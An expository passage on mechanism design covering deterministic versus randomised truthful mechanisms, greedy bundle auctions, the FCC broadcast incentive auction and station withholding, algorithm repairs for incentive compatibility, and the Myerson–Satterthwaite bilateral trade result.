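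Frank Yang and Kai Hao Yang prove in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* that, for any yes-or-no decision with two agents, a BIC mechanism gives every type the same average utility as a deterministic DSIC mechanism only if the two mechanisms make the same decision at almost every profile. They assume independent private types, each a single number with a continuous distribution, and utility that is linear in the type and in money.

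A short argument shows why. Let $c(v_1)$ be agent 2's threshold under the deterministic DSIC rule, and score each profile by $v_2-c(v_1)$. For any rule $q$, the expected score of the profiles at which the project goes ahead is

$$\mathbb E\big[q(v)\,(v_2-c(v_1))\big]=\mathbb E\big[v_2\,Q_2(v_2)\big]-\mathbb E\big[c(v_1)\,Q_1(v_1)\big],$$

which depends only on the two agents' average chances. Rules with the same averages therefore have the same expected score. The deterministic rule has the highest score possible, because it builds exactly when the score is not negative. Any other rule with the same averages must also build whenever the score is positive and never when it is negative, so it is the same rule.

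For two agents and a yes-or-no decision, the designer therefore has to choose between truthfulness ex post and avoiding lotteries, unless the original mechanism already had both properties. Otherwise, the DSIC replacements of Gershkov and colleagues need lotteries, and the deterministic replacements of Chen and colleagues are not truthful ex post.

The argument relies on agent 2's threshold depending on just one other type. With three residents and a majority vote, a low resident gets the project if both others are high, which happens 1/4 of the time, and a high resident gets it 3/4 of the time. This rule is deterministic, and it is DSIC if a high resident pays 1/2 whenever their vote is decisive, so these averages can be achieved without a lottery. But majority voting doesn't replace the lottery between two residents, because it gives a say to a third person who had none.

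### Agents who toss the coin themselves

A deterministic mechanism can produce a random outcome if an agent chooses at random. Suppose a seller posts a price of 8 and a buyer who values the item at exactly 8 tosses a coin. The item then sells half the time, which no deterministic direct mechanism with truthful reports can reproduce. The revelation principle therefore fails for deterministic mechanisms, as Roland Strausz pointed out in 2003.

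Jarman and Meisner (2017), in *Deterministic Mechanisms, the Revelation Principle, and Ex-Post Constraints*, show when a designer can ignore this. Types and outcomes must be finite, agents must have dominant strategies, and every other constraint, such as participation or a budget, must hold whatever the other agents do. Then for any deterministic mechanism in which agents randomise, some deterministic direct mechanism gives the designer at least as high a payoff at every type profile. This is because every action played in a dominant mixed strategy is itself dominant, so the designer can choose its preferred one. In the example, the buyer with value 8 always buys.

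The result starts from mechanisms that already have dominant strategies, so it does not help to replace a Bayesian rule. It also fails if participation only has to be worthwhile on average. Strausz gives a two-agent example in which the agents' randomising guarantees them their outside option.

### A random threshold

If the town accepts a lottery, it can hold it before anyone reports. It draws a number $u$ evenly from $[0,1]$ and builds if the rule's probability of building is at least $u$. In the example, one high report is enough if the draw is at most 1/2, and both reports must be high if it is above 1/2. Each profile has the same probability of building as before, but for any given $u$ the rule is deterministic and monotone, so it has threshold prices. If one high report is enough, a resident pays 1/2 when theirs is the only high report. If both are needed, each resident pays 1/2 when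 both are high.

With threshold prices, a high resident pays 1/4 on average against either kind of neighbour, the same as with the flat charge. Now suppose the draw leaks out, with $u=0.8$, and the neighbour is low, so the town will not build. With the flat charge, a high resident who knows this would report low and save 1/4. With threshold prices, she gains nothing by lying, and nobody pays more than the project is worth to them. The flat-charge mechanism is truthful in expectation, meaning on average over its own lottery, while the threshold version is truthful for every draw. This matters if agents dislike risk or suspect that someone has seen the draw.

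Yang and Yang show that every monotone rule for a yes-or-no decision splits up in this way, whatever the number of agents. The resulting rules are nested, meaning that whenever the town builds under a stricter rule, it also builds under a looser one. Only one split into nested rules exists, though mixtures of rules that are not nested may give the same probabilities. Here, for example, the town could toss a coin to choose which resident decides.

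Money is one reason to want a lottery. Suppose the project costs 1/2 and types are uniform on $[0,1]$:

| | Chance of building | Average payments | Average cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must be high | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | +1/8 |
| One high report is enough | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | −1/8 |
| Coin toss between the two rules | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The looser rule yields more surplus but runs a deficit, so the coin toss selects it only as often as the budget allows. Yang and Yang prove that some mixture of two nested rules always maximises expected surplus when truthfulness and participation have to hold at every profile but payments have to cover the cost only on average. The probability of a yes therefore takes at most one value other than 0 and 1. The two rules need not be the ones in the table.

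### Items and three bidders

For an item, the lottery also has to determine who wins. With two bidders, a single draw $u$ is enough. Bidder 1 wins if $u\le x_1(v)$ and bidder 2 wins if $u>1-x_2(v)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are their chances of winning. These chances add up to at most 1, so the bidders never both win. Under a pointwise monotone rule, raising a bidder's report can only widen the range of draws that bidder wins. One end of that range is fixed, so the bidder still wins every draw they won before. Every pointwise monotone rule for two bidders can therefore be made truthful for every coin flip.

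A third bidder's range would have to go in the middle, where it moves when that bidder's report changes the others' chances. Some rules for three bidders cannot be split up. Suppose bidder 1 has type 1, 2 or 3, and bidders 2 and 3 each have a low or high type. In seven of the twelve possible profiles, two bidders toss a coin for the item and the winner gets it free.

| Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 | Coin toss between |
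|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | bidders 1 and 3 |
| 2 | low | low | bidders 1 and 2 |
| 2 | high | low | bidders 1 and 2 |
| 3 | high | low | bidders 1 and 3 |
| 3 | high | high | bidders 1 and 3 |
| 1 | high | high | bidders 1 and 2 |
| 1 | low | high | bidders 2 and 3 |

Five profiles remain. Bidder 1 wins with probability 1/2 if its type is 3 and both others are low, if its type is 1 and only bidder 2 is high, or if its type is 2 and both others are high. In the other two profiles, the seller keeps the item. No bidder's report affects its own chance of winning, so the rule is truthful in expectation.

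Suppose the rule were a mixture of deterministic monotone rules. Under each of them, a bidder's own report could not affect whether it wins, because a higher report never turns a win into a loss, and turning a loss into a win would raise the bidder's average chance of winning, which does not depend on its report. Each row differs from the next in one bidder's report, as does the last row from the first, and that bidder takes part in both coin tosses, so it wins in both rows or in neither. Every deterministic rule in the mixture must therefore divide the seven rows into neighbouring pairs with the same winner, which is impossible because seven is odd.

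Participation is easier to guarantee than truthfulness. As the first section noted, a mechanism that is ex-post IR never charges a winner more than its value if winners pay $t_i/q_i$ and losers pay nothing. This works for any number of bidders and needs no split into deterministic rules, but it doesn't make the mechanism truthful for every coin flip. In the ironed auction described earlier, a bidder of type 6 facing a rival of type 3 wins for certain and pays 3.38. If it knew it would win a tie, it would report 3 and pay 2.38. Drawing the tie-break first and charging thresholds removes this incentive. The bidder then pays 2.38 or 4.38, depending on the draw.

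### Which auctions can do without a lottery

Auctions are less restrictive than yes-or-no decisions because a seller can keep the item. The cancelled second-price auction in the last section was deterministic and DSIC, and it matched the averages of two different rules. *On the equivalence of Bayesian and deterministic dominant strategy implementation* (Arigapudi, 2018) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a deterministic DSIC auction to match a rule's averages when all bidders are treated alike. *Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) drops the symmetry requirement for two bidders with continuous types.

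Let $X_i(s)$ be bidder $i$'s average chance of winning when its type is at percentile $s$ of its distribution, written as a number from 0 to 1, and suppose that it rises strictly with $s$. Liu and colleagues prove that a deterministic DSIC auction with these chances exists if and only if

$$X_2\big(X_1(s)\big)\le s\quad\text{for every } s .$$

The first step is to rearrange the auction so that bidder 1 at percentile $s$ beats exactly the rivals below percentile $X_1(s)$. A rival just below $X_1(s)$ loses whenever bidder 1's percentile is $s$ or higher, so its chance of winning is at most $s$.

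If the two bidders have the same chances, the condition reduces to $X(s)\le s$, which means that no type may win more often than it would if the item always went to the higher bidder. An auction that gives the item to the higher bidder half the time and otherwise tosses a coin has $X(s)=\tfrac14+\tfrac s2$, which exceeds $s$ for every type below the median. Only a lottery can give low types such good chances and remain truthful ex post.

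For three bidders, Liu and colleagues solve only the case in which each bidder's chance is a constant $c_i$. A deterministic DSIC auction can deliver these chances exactly when

$$c_1+c_2+c_3+2\sqrt{c_1c_2c_3}\le 1 .$$

If three bidders have equal chances, each can win with probability at most 1/4, compared with 1/3 in a lottery. Each gets 1/4 if bidder 1 wins when bidder 2 is below the median and bidder 3 above it, bidder 2 wins when 3 is below and 1 above, and bidder 3 wins when 1 is below and 2 above. When all three are on the same side, the seller keeps the item. If bidder 3 never wins, its report can decide between the other two, giving them 1/2 each. With only two bidders, both cannot have a constant positive chance, because each one's success would depend only on the other's report, and at some profiles both would win.

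A seller who cares only about total revenue and surplus is much less restricted. Liu and colleagues show that if types are continuous and the problem is regular in Myerson's sense, deterministic DSIC auctions can achieve every combination of expected revenue and surplus on the efficient frontier of randomised BIC auctions. For identical bidders with uniform values, these auctions can achieve every feasible combination, including inefficient ones.

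With discrete types, requiring a deterministic auction to be DSIC rather than BIC can rule out a point on the efficient frontier. Liu and colleagues take two bidders who each value the item at 100, 10 or 1, with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and check all 19,683 deterministic allocation rules by computer. Only four rules achieve one point on the efficient frontier of deterministic BIC auctions, with revenue of 85 and surplus of 96.2275, and none of them is DSIC. In one of these auctions, when bidder 2 reports 1, bidder 1 wins with a report of 1 or 100 but loses with a report of 10.

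## Greedy selection of winners: bundles of goods and the United States broadcast auction

With a single item or a yes-or-no project, the designer can always find the best outcome because there are only a few to compare. When an auctioneer sells many goods at once to bidders who want different bundles, the number of possible allocations grows so quickly that there is often no known way to find the best one in reasonable time. Threshold prices can still be used, because they require only that a higher report never hurts a bidder's chance of winning. A quick rule of thumb can meet this condition even if it sometimes picks the wrong winners.

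### Ranking bids for bundles

Suppose a seller has two goods, A and B. Bidder 1 wants A and values it at 10. Bidder 2 values the two goods together at 14.5 and has no use for either alone. Bidder 3 wants B and values it at 5. The best allocation serves bidders 1 and 3, for a total value of 15.

Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham (2002), in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, studied auctions of this kind with any number of goods, in which each bidder wants one particular bundle. Their auctioneer scores each bid by dividing its amount by the square root of the number of goods in the bundle. Starting from the highest score, the auctioneer accepts each bid whose goods are all still available. Computer scientists call this procedure greedy because it takes the most attractive option at each step and never goes back. In the example, the scores are 10, $14.5/\sqrt2\approx10.25$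 and 5. Bidder 2 has the highest score and wins both goods, so the total value is 14.5 instead of 15.

Dividing each bid by the square root of the number of goods it covers is a compromise between ranking bids by amount and ranking them by amount per good. Suppose there are 100 goods. Ranked by amount, one bid of 1.01 for all the goods would beat 100 bids of 1 for a single good each. Ranked by amount per good, a bid of 1.01 for one good would beat a bid of 100 for all of them. In both cases, the winners' total value is about a hundredth of what it could be. Lehmann and colleagues prove that with $k$ goods the square root rule always achieves at least $1/\sqrt k$ of the best total, which is a tenth in this example. They also show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a substantially better fraction, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for a large family of problems that most computer scientists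 believe to be intractable. These are worst-case results, and the greedy rule does much better on average in the experiments they cite.

### Charging for the harm to others

The best-known way to price bundles is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which extends the second-price auction. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each bidder pays the loss it causes the others, which is their total value without it minus their total value with it. In the example, bidder 1 pays $14.5-5=9.5$ and bidder 3 pays $14.5-10=4.5$. These payments are also their thresholds. Bidder 1, for instance, wins as long as its bid plus 5 is more than 14.5.

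Under VCG payments, a bidder's payoff is the total value of the chosen allocation minus an amount the bidder cannot influence. The bidder therefore wants the total to be as high as possible, and the auctioneer can find the highest total only if the bidder reports truthfully.

The argument fails if the auctioneer selects winners greedily but keeps the same payment formula. Bidder 1 loses with a truthful bid of 10. If it bids 10.3, it overtakes bidder 2, and bidder 3 gets B. The greedy rule would have given the others a total value of 14.5 without bidder 1, and now they get 5, so bidder 1 pays 9.5 and gains 0.5. This gain equals the increase in total value, from 14.5 to 15, that its lie produces.

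| Bidder 1's bid | Winners | Bidder 1's gain, VCG-style payment | Bidder 1's gain, threshold price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the truth) | Bidder 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.3 | Bidders 1 and 3 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

If everyone is truthful, bidder 2 wins and pays 15, the total value the other two would have had without it. This leaves it 0.5 worse off than if it had stayed out, so the VCG-style payment violates ex-post IR as well as truthfulness.

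Threshold prices avoid both problems. Bidder 1 needs a score of 10.25 to win, so winning would cost it 10.25, more than A is worth to it. Bidder 2 needs a score above 10, so it pays $10\sqrt2\approx14.14$ and gains 0.36. To find a winner's threshold, the auctioneer looks down the list for the first bid that lost only because of that winner and multiplies that bid's score by the square root of the size of the winner's bundle. If there is no such bid, the winner pays nothing.

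In the auction of Lehmann and colleagues, a bidder can also lie about which bundle it wants. They prove that such a lie never helps if the rule also treats a bid for fewer goods at least as well as a bid for more. If bidder 1 claimed to want both goods, it would have to pay 14.5 for them instead of 10.25 for A.

### Low prices, joint lies and second choices

Greedy threshold prices can raise very little revenue. Suppose one bidder offers 20 for A, another offers 15 for B, and a third offers 20 for both, which gives a score of 14.14. The first two win and pay nothing, because if either had bid zero, the other would still have ranked above the third bidder and blocked it. The VCG mechanism would have charged the first bidder 5.

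The two small bidders can exploit this together, though neither could gain by lying alone. Suppose A and B are worth only 8 each to them. If they bid truthfully, the third bidder wins and pays $8\sqrt2\approx11.3$. But if both bid 15, each one's bid lowers the other's threshold to zero, and they get the goods for free.

The guarantee also depends on each bidder wanting just one bundle. Suppose bidder 1 still bids 10 for A, and a rival would take either B alone or both goods. The rival's value for B alone is below 10, so under the greedy rule it gets both goods if it bids more than 14.14 for them, and otherwise gets only B. As with a single item, the price of each bundle cannot depend on the rival's own bids. A rival who values both goods at just over 14.14 and B alone at just under 10 gets both, so it will bid truthfully only if both goods cost at most 4.14 more than B. A rival who values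 both at just under 14.14 and B alone at almost nothing gets only B, so it will bid truthfully only if both goods cost at least about 14.14 more than B. No prices satisfy both conditions. Lehmann and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that no payments can make the greedy rule truthful for bidders with two acceptable bundles. The same difficulty arises with other agents who have several private numbers.

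### Buying television channels

In 2016 and 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the United States communications regulator, ran a greedy auction on a much larger scale. It planned to free the upper television channels for mobile broadband by buying out some stations, moving the rest into the remaining channels, and selling the cleared spectrum to wireless carriers. The part in which stations sold is called the reverse auction because the bidders were sellers and prices went down.

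Milgrom and Segal (2020), who advised the FCC on the auction's design, explain it in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*. The stations that stayed on the air had to fit into fewer channels, subject to more than a million constraints that prevented interference between neighbours. Even checking whether a given set of stations fits is a hard computational problem, and the FCC found that it could not, in reasonable time, identify the most valuable set that fits. This ruled out VCG payments, because each one is the difference between two maximum total values. With 2,000 stations, an error of 1% in one total changes a payment by 20 times the value of an average station.

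Instead, the FCC made every station a high opening offer and lowered the offers in rounds. Each round worked as follows:

- Before cutting a station's offer, the FCC's software checked whether it could still find a channel for that station alongside all the stations that had already left the auction.
- If it could, the FCC cut the offer. The station could accept the lower price or leave, in which case it stayed on the air and received nothing.
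- If it could not, the offer froze, and the station sold at that price unless the auction later resumed.

For sellers, the usual conditions are reversed. A station reports the lowest price it would accept, a lower report must never hurt its chance of selling, and its threshold is the highest report with which it would still have sold. Suppose three stations are worth 100, 300 and 500 to their owners, and only one channel is left. All three receive the same offer, which falls from 900. When it reaches 500, the station worth 500 leaves the auction and takes the channel. The other two no longer fit, so they sell for 500 each. Either of them would have taken the channel if it had reported more than 500, so 500 is its threshold.

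The rule is monotone because a station willing to accept less stays in the auction longer, but it does not always buy the right stations. Milgrom and Segal give the example of three stations in a row, where the middle one interferes with both neighbours but the outer two do not interfere with each other. Suppose the middle station is worth 100 and the outer ones 60 and 10. It is best to buy the outer stations, which loses 70 in value. Suppose also that the FCC offers the middle station twice the base price because it blocks two others. When the base price reaches 60, the more valuable outer station leaves, and the middle station's offer freezes at 120. The other outer station still fits, so its offer keeps falling until it leaves too. The FCC buys the middle station and loses 100 in value, but the price of 120 is still a threshold, so no station has a reason to lie. The VCG mechanism would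 have bought the two outer stations for 90 and 40. In this example, the greedy auction loses 30 more in value than VCG but costs the FCC 10 less.

The FCC's actual offers were a base price times a weight for each station, proportional to

$$\sqrt{\text{population served}\times\text{number of interference constraints}} .$$

Stations therefore left the auction roughly in order of their value divided by their weight, much as bids for bundles are ranked by value divided by the square root of size. Stations that were hard to fit in got higher offers, which made them more likely to sell.

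### A check that may fail, and a group that cannot all gain

The auction needed about 75,000 checks of whether a station would still fit. In simulations, the software solved more than 99% of such checks within two seconds. When it ran out of time without an answer, the FCC assumed that the station would not fit. The FCC might therefore freeze an offer too early and pay too much, but stations still had no reason to misreport. A station only has to know that its offer never rises and that it can leave whenever the offer falls. It should then stay as long as the offer is at least its value, even if it does not understand or trust the software.

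Falling offers also let a station sell without disclosing how little it would have accepted, whereas a sealed-bid version with the same thresholds would require every station to report its full value. The designers thought this privacy might matter to owners worried about how others would use the information.

Milgrom and Segal also prove that no group of stations can lie in a way that makes all its members better off. The first member to depart from truthful bidding gains nothing. If it leaves while the offer is at least its value, it gives up any chance of a gain. If it stays when the offer is below its value, it can only sell at a loss or leave later. Groups can gain by lying in the greedy bundle auction, as the two bidders who each bid 15 showed, and in the VCG mechanism, which would pay 100 to each outer station in the row of three if both asked for nothing.

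### What the FCC bought

The FCC could buy stations only if the carriers' bids covered the cost. If they did not, it reduced how much spectrum it wanted to clear and resumed the auction. That left more channels for the stations that stayed on the air, so frozen offers could start falling again. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) lists the four stages.

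| Spectrum to be cleared (MHz) | Price of the stations (billions of dollars) | Carriers' offers (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 86.4 | 23.1 |
| 114 | 54.6 | 21.5 |
| 108 | 40.3 | 19.7 |
| 84 | 10.1 | 19.6 |

A falling-price auction stays truthful when extended in this way. If a VCG auction had a rule that cancelled the sale when payments exceeded the budget, a winner could gain by asking for more, because the higher bid would lower the other winners' payments and make cancellation less likely.

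According to the FCC's summary, reproduced in the trade publication Cablefax, the auction paid 175 stations a total of 10.05 billion dollars. The largest payment to one station was 304 million dollars, and the largest to a non-commercial station was 194 million. Thirty stations took money to move to a lower band of channels, and the others gave up their channels. According to TelecomTV's *FCC announces results of world's first broadcast incentive auction*, carriers bid 19.8 billion dollars for 70 MHz, slightly more than the figure in the table. Another 957 stations, which had not sold, had to change channels.

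Nobody knows how far this outcome was from the best one, because computing the best one for the whole country is impossible in practice. Milgrom and Segal report simulations with 202 stations in and around New York, a problem small enough to solve exactly. On average, the stations that the falling-price auction bought were worth 5% more in total than the cheapest set that would have cleared the spectrum. The auction paid 24% less than the VCG mechanism and took 1.5 hours of computing time, while VCG took more than 90 days. These simulations assume that each station has a separate owner who bids truthfully, but many real stations did not have separate owners.

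### Owners of several stations

An owner of two stations may be able to raise the price of one by withdrawing the other, because the report for one station can set the other's threshold.

Doraszelski and colleagues illustrate this with the same three stations, worth 100, 300 and 500, of which only one can stay on the air. Suppose one firm owns the two cheaper ones. If it bids truthfully, it sells both for 500 each and earns $400+200=600$. If it instead withdraws the station worth 300 at the opening offer of 900, that station takes the only channel and the prices for the other two freeze at 900. The firm then earns $900-100=800$ on the station it sells, because it gives up 200 on the withdrawn station but gains 400 on the other. The FCC still buys two stations, but it pays 1,800 instead of 1,000 and takes the station worth 500 off the air instead of the one worth 300.

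This is consistent with Milgrom and Segal's result about groups. A separate owner of the station worth 300 would refuse to withdraw it and lose 200, but an owner of both stations accepts that loss because it also collects the gain. Withholding is most profitable when the withdrawn station would have earned little by selling and the station kept in the auction has a large weight, which magnifies any rise in the base price.

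To gauge the effect in the real auction, Doraszelski and colleagues estimated each station's value from its likely cash flow and from past sales of stations and licences. They then simulated the auction for 100 random draws of these values. In one version, every station bid truthfully. In the other, owners of several stations in the same local market could withdraw some of them at the start, and they looked for all the equilibria of this version.

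| | 126 MHz target | 84 MHz target |
|---|---|---|
| Payments if all stations bid truthfully (billions of dollars) | 15.8 | 2.5 |
| Average payments if owners can withhold stations (billions of dollars) | 22.5 | 2.8 |
| Increase in payments | 42.4% | 13.5% |
| Increase for owners of several stations in a market | 46.1% | 14.5% |
| Increase for owners of one station in a market | 40.5% | 12.9% |

Owners with only one station in a market do not withhold it, but they receive nearly two thirds of the extra money at the 84 MHz target. A few withdrawals are enough to raise prices. At that target, 498 stations shared a market with another station of the same owner, and only about 29 of them withdrew in the equilibria. The effect is larger at the higher target because the FCC then has to buy more valuable stations, whose values differ more, so each withdrawal raises the price more.

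The simulated payments are far below the 10.1 billion dollars the FCC paid, so the dollar amounts are a rough guide at best. Doraszelski and colleagues attribute much of the gap to two simplifications. They assumed that every eligible station took part, although only 1,029 of 2,194 did, and that owners did not coordinate across local markets. Relaxing these assumptions raises the simulated payments. The researchers regard their estimate of the effect of withholding as conservative.

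The losing bids provide some evidence on whether stations bid truthfully. The FCC kept them confidential for two years, as TV Technology's *FCC Reveals Losing Bids, Bidders in TV Incentive Auction* reported. After their release, Doraszelski and colleagues compared the prices at which stations left the auction with the stations' estimated values. Among commercial stations whose owners had no other station in the country, exit prices rose nearly one for one with estimated values, as they should if owners bid truthfully. The match was much worse for stations, many of them non-commercial, that the researchers valued only by their licences.

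The behaviour of three private equity firms also fits the theory. They bought 48 stations before the auction, sold 19 of them in it and sold another 26 soon afterwards. They made large profits on the stations they sold to the FCC and lost money on the others. One firm, NRJ, paid $245 million for 15 stations and received $640 million for seven of them. Withholding could produce this pattern, but so could misjudging which stations the FCC would need, so the pattern does not prove intent. The three firms account for only 4% of chain-owned stations, and most common ownership long predates the auction.

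Milgrom and Segal acknowledge that truthful bidding is no longer optimal for owners of several stations. They considered it more important to attract the hundreds of small broadcasters with low values, most of whom would sell at most one station in a market and could not afford expensive advisers. They add that investors bought multiple stations in individual markets only after the design was largely complete. Doraszelski and colleagues suggest a modest change that would stop owners from withdrawing only the stations that were unlikely to fetch much. This would have reduced the increase in payments by 71% to 89%, depending on the target.

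### Repairing an algorithm that is not monotone

The greedy auctions above are monotone by design. Many fast algorithms for hard allocation problems are not, because a small change in one bid can change the course of the search. *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Hartline and Lucier, 2009) shows how to repair any such algorithm when each agent has one private number, types are independent across agents, the designer knows their distribution, and the goal is to maximize total surplus.

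Suppose an agent's value is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the algorithm serves it with the average chances in the second column.

| Agent's value | Original chance | Repaired chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3/4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The agent's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in the middle, so no payments make the algorithm BIC. To repair it, the designer replaces any reported value between 1/4 and 3/4 with a new one drawn at random from the same range, then runs the algorithm on the new value. Every report in the range now leads to the same average chance of 0.4. The other agents' average chances don't change, because the values that enter the algorithm have the same distribution as before. The designer can therefore repair each agent's chances separately.

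Surplus does not fall either. The repair moves some of the agent's chance of winning from lower values to higher ones, which here raises the expected value that the agent receives from 0.269 to 0.281. To choose the ranges, Hartline and Lucier apply Myerson's ironing construction to the chances of winning rather than to the virtual values.

The designer has to estimate these chances by running the algorithm many times on random types. Because the estimates contain errors, an agent's chance of winning might still drop slightly as its report rises. Hartline and Lucier remove these drops by mixing in a small share of another rule whose chances clearly rise with the report. The resulting mechanism is exactly BIC, and its expected surplus is lower than the original algorithm's by at most an amount that the designer can make as small as it likes by using more computing time. Losers pay nothing and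 no winner pays more than its report, so the mechanism is also ex-post IR.

Later work extended the repair to agents with several private numbers. *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments* (Bei and Huang, 2010) handled agents with a small number of possible types, but an agent could still gain a little by lying. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues, 2017) removed this incentive.

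These repairs guarantee only BIC. The auction that withholds the item when bids are far apart is already monotone on average, so Hartline and Lucier's procedure would leave it unchanged, even though it has no threshold prices. By the theorem of Gershkov and colleagues, some DSIC rule has the same expected surplus. But finding that rule means solving one minimisation problem over all type profiles, and 50 agents with two types each have more than 10^15 profiles.

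### Why there is no general repair for DSIC

*On the Impossibility of Black-Box Transformations in Mechanism Design* (Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier, 2011) asks whether a general repair could do better, judged by its worst case instead of its average. A general repair is a procedure that can run the algorithm on any reports but does not know the constraints of the underlying problem. Hartline and Lucier's repair already fails by this standard, because redrawing a bid can replace a high value with a low one at a profile where the high value matters.

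Chawla and colleagues prove that any fast general method for making every algorithm truthful, whatever the others report, must worsen some algorithms' worst-case guarantees by a factor that grows like a power of the problem size. This holds even if the mechanism only has to be truthful in expectation.

If the algorithm serves an agent at one profile but not when the agent raises its report, the repair must serve the agent more often at the higher report or less often at the lower one. Serving it at the higher report requires a feasible allocation that includes the agent. The repair can find one only by running the algorithm on the right profile, and there may be far too many profiles to search. It therefore has to reduce the agent's chance of being served at the lower report, where the algorithm was doing well.

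The prospects are worse when the goal is not total surplus. Chawla and colleagues show that if the designer wants to minimise the time at which the last of several machines finishes, no general repair exists, even if the mechanism only has to be BIC and perform well on average.

The result for surplus does not rule out repairs that use the structure of a particular problem. *Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (Huang, Wang and Zhou, 2011) gives one for symmetric problems, in which any feasible allocation remains feasible after the agents swap places. The repair makes any algorithm for such a problem truthful with essentially the same worst-case guarantee, and it does not require the distribution of types. The sale of identical units is symmetric if each buyer wants one, but the sale of bundles and the broadcast auction are not, because feasibility depends on which goods each bidder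 wants or which stations are neighbours.

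## Trade between one buyer and one seller: who funds the thresholds

The FCC could pay stations their thresholds because wireless carriers provided the money. When one owner sells one item to one buyer, the buyer's payment is the only money available. Suppose the item is worth $v$ to the buyer and $c$ to the seller, where $v$ and $c$ are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. Each trader knows only its own value and gains nothing without a trade. A trade creates a gain of $v-c$, so it is efficient whenever $v$ exceeds $c$. Efficient trade creates an average gain of 1/6 over all pairs of values.

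### Thresholds on both sides

The efficient trading rule is monotone for both traders, so each has a threshold. The buyer's threshold is $c$. The seller's, as with the television stations, is the highest report that still leads to a trade, which is $v$. So the buyer pays $c$ and the seller receives $v$.

When the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.2, the buyer pays 0.2 and the seller receives 0.9. Each gains 0.7, the whole gain from trade, so together they gain twice what the trade creates. The mechanism is EPIC and ex-post IR, but an outside party must supply the other 0.7. The deficit is $v-c$ in every trade, and its expected value is 1/6, equal to the expected gain from efficient trade.

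### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that efficient trade can require a subsidy even when the designer asks only for BIC and interim IR. If the two values are independent and have positive densities on intervals that overlap, no BIC and interim IR mechanism can trade exactly when trade is efficient, unless an outsider pays a subsidy.

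Under the efficient rule, a buyer of type $v$ trades with probability $v$, so by the payment formula its average gain is at least $v^2/2$. A seller of type $c$ trades with probability $1-c$, so its average gain is at least $(1-c)^2/2$. Each of these bounds averages 1/6 over types. The traders must therefore gain at least 1/3 between them on average, but trade creates only 1/6, so the subsidy must be at least 1/6. Threshold prices require the same subsidy, so giving up truthfulness ex post does not reduce it.

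For other distributions, let $F_S(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ be the probabilities that the seller's and the buyer's values are at most $t$. The smallest subsidy is

$$\int F_S(t)\,\big(1-F_B(t)\big)\,dt$$

over the range where the two intervals overlap. If both values have the same range, this equals the entire average gain from efficient trade.

The theorem requires the traders' values to have densities. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3, each equally likely. Selling at a price of 2 if both agree is efficient and needs no subsidy, because trade is efficient only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3.

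### Trading less often

Without a subsidy, the designer has to give up some efficient trades, and Myerson's virtual values show which ones. A buyer who trades pays $2v-1$ on average over its types, as in an auction, and by the same calculation a seller must receive $2c$. The budget can therefore balance on average only if $2v-1-2c$ averages at least zero over the trades that take place, which means the gap $v-c$ must average at least 1/2. Under efficient trade, the gap averages 1/3.

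Canceling the trades with the smallest gaps raises the average gap with the least loss, because those trades create the least gain. If the rule trades only when $v\ge c+k$, the average gap is $(1+2k)/3$, which reaches 1/2 at $k=\tfrac14$. Trade then happens with probability 9/32, and average gains are $\tfrac{9}{32}\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{9}{64}$, or 27/32 of the efficient amount. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no BIC and interim IR mechanism achieves higher average gains without a subsidy. Economists call this maximum the second best.

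With threshold prices, the buyer pays $c+\tfrac14$ and the seller receives $v-\tfrac14$, so the amount left over is

$$\Big(c+\tfrac14\Big)-\Big(v-\tfrac14\Big)=\tfrac12-(v-c).$$

The difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives averages zero, but is rarely zero in any one trade. If the buyer's value is 0.6 and the seller's is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.55 and the seller receives 0.35, which leaves 0.2. If the values are 0.9 and 0.2, the buyer pays 0.45 and the seller receives 0.65, which is 0.2 short. An intermediary who handled many such trades would break even in the long run, but two people trading once would have nobody to cover a deficit.

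An intermediary who wants a profit arranges even less trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite find that it maximizes its profit by allowing trade only when $v\ge c+\tfrac12$, again at threshold prices. The buyer pays $c+\tfrac12$, the seller receives $v-\tfrac12$, and the intermediary keeps the difference, $1-(v-c)$, which is never negative. Its average profit is 1/24. Average gains from trade fall to 1/12, and the buyer and seller keep half of that.

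For other distributions, the best rule can be more complicated. *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* shows that, whatever weight a designer puts on each type's utility, it can achieve the best balanced outcome by trading when the buyer's value exceeds some increasing function of the seller's. The rule may first have to replace the value of each seller in a single interval with a random draw from the interval's two endpoints.

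### The same trades in a double auction

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a procedure in which both traders make sealed offers. If the buyer's offer is at least the seller's, they trade at a price between the two, which in the split-the-difference version is the average. With uniform values, this version has an equilibrium in which the buyer offers $\tfrac23v+\tfrac1{12}$ and the seller asks for $\tfrac23c+\tfrac14$.

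The buyer's offer is high enough to trade exactly when $v\ge c+\tfrac14$, so this auction produces the second-best trades. The price is $(v+c+\tfrac12)/3$. The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, so the budget balances at every profile. No truthful trader loses, because the price is between $c$ and $v$ whenever they trade.

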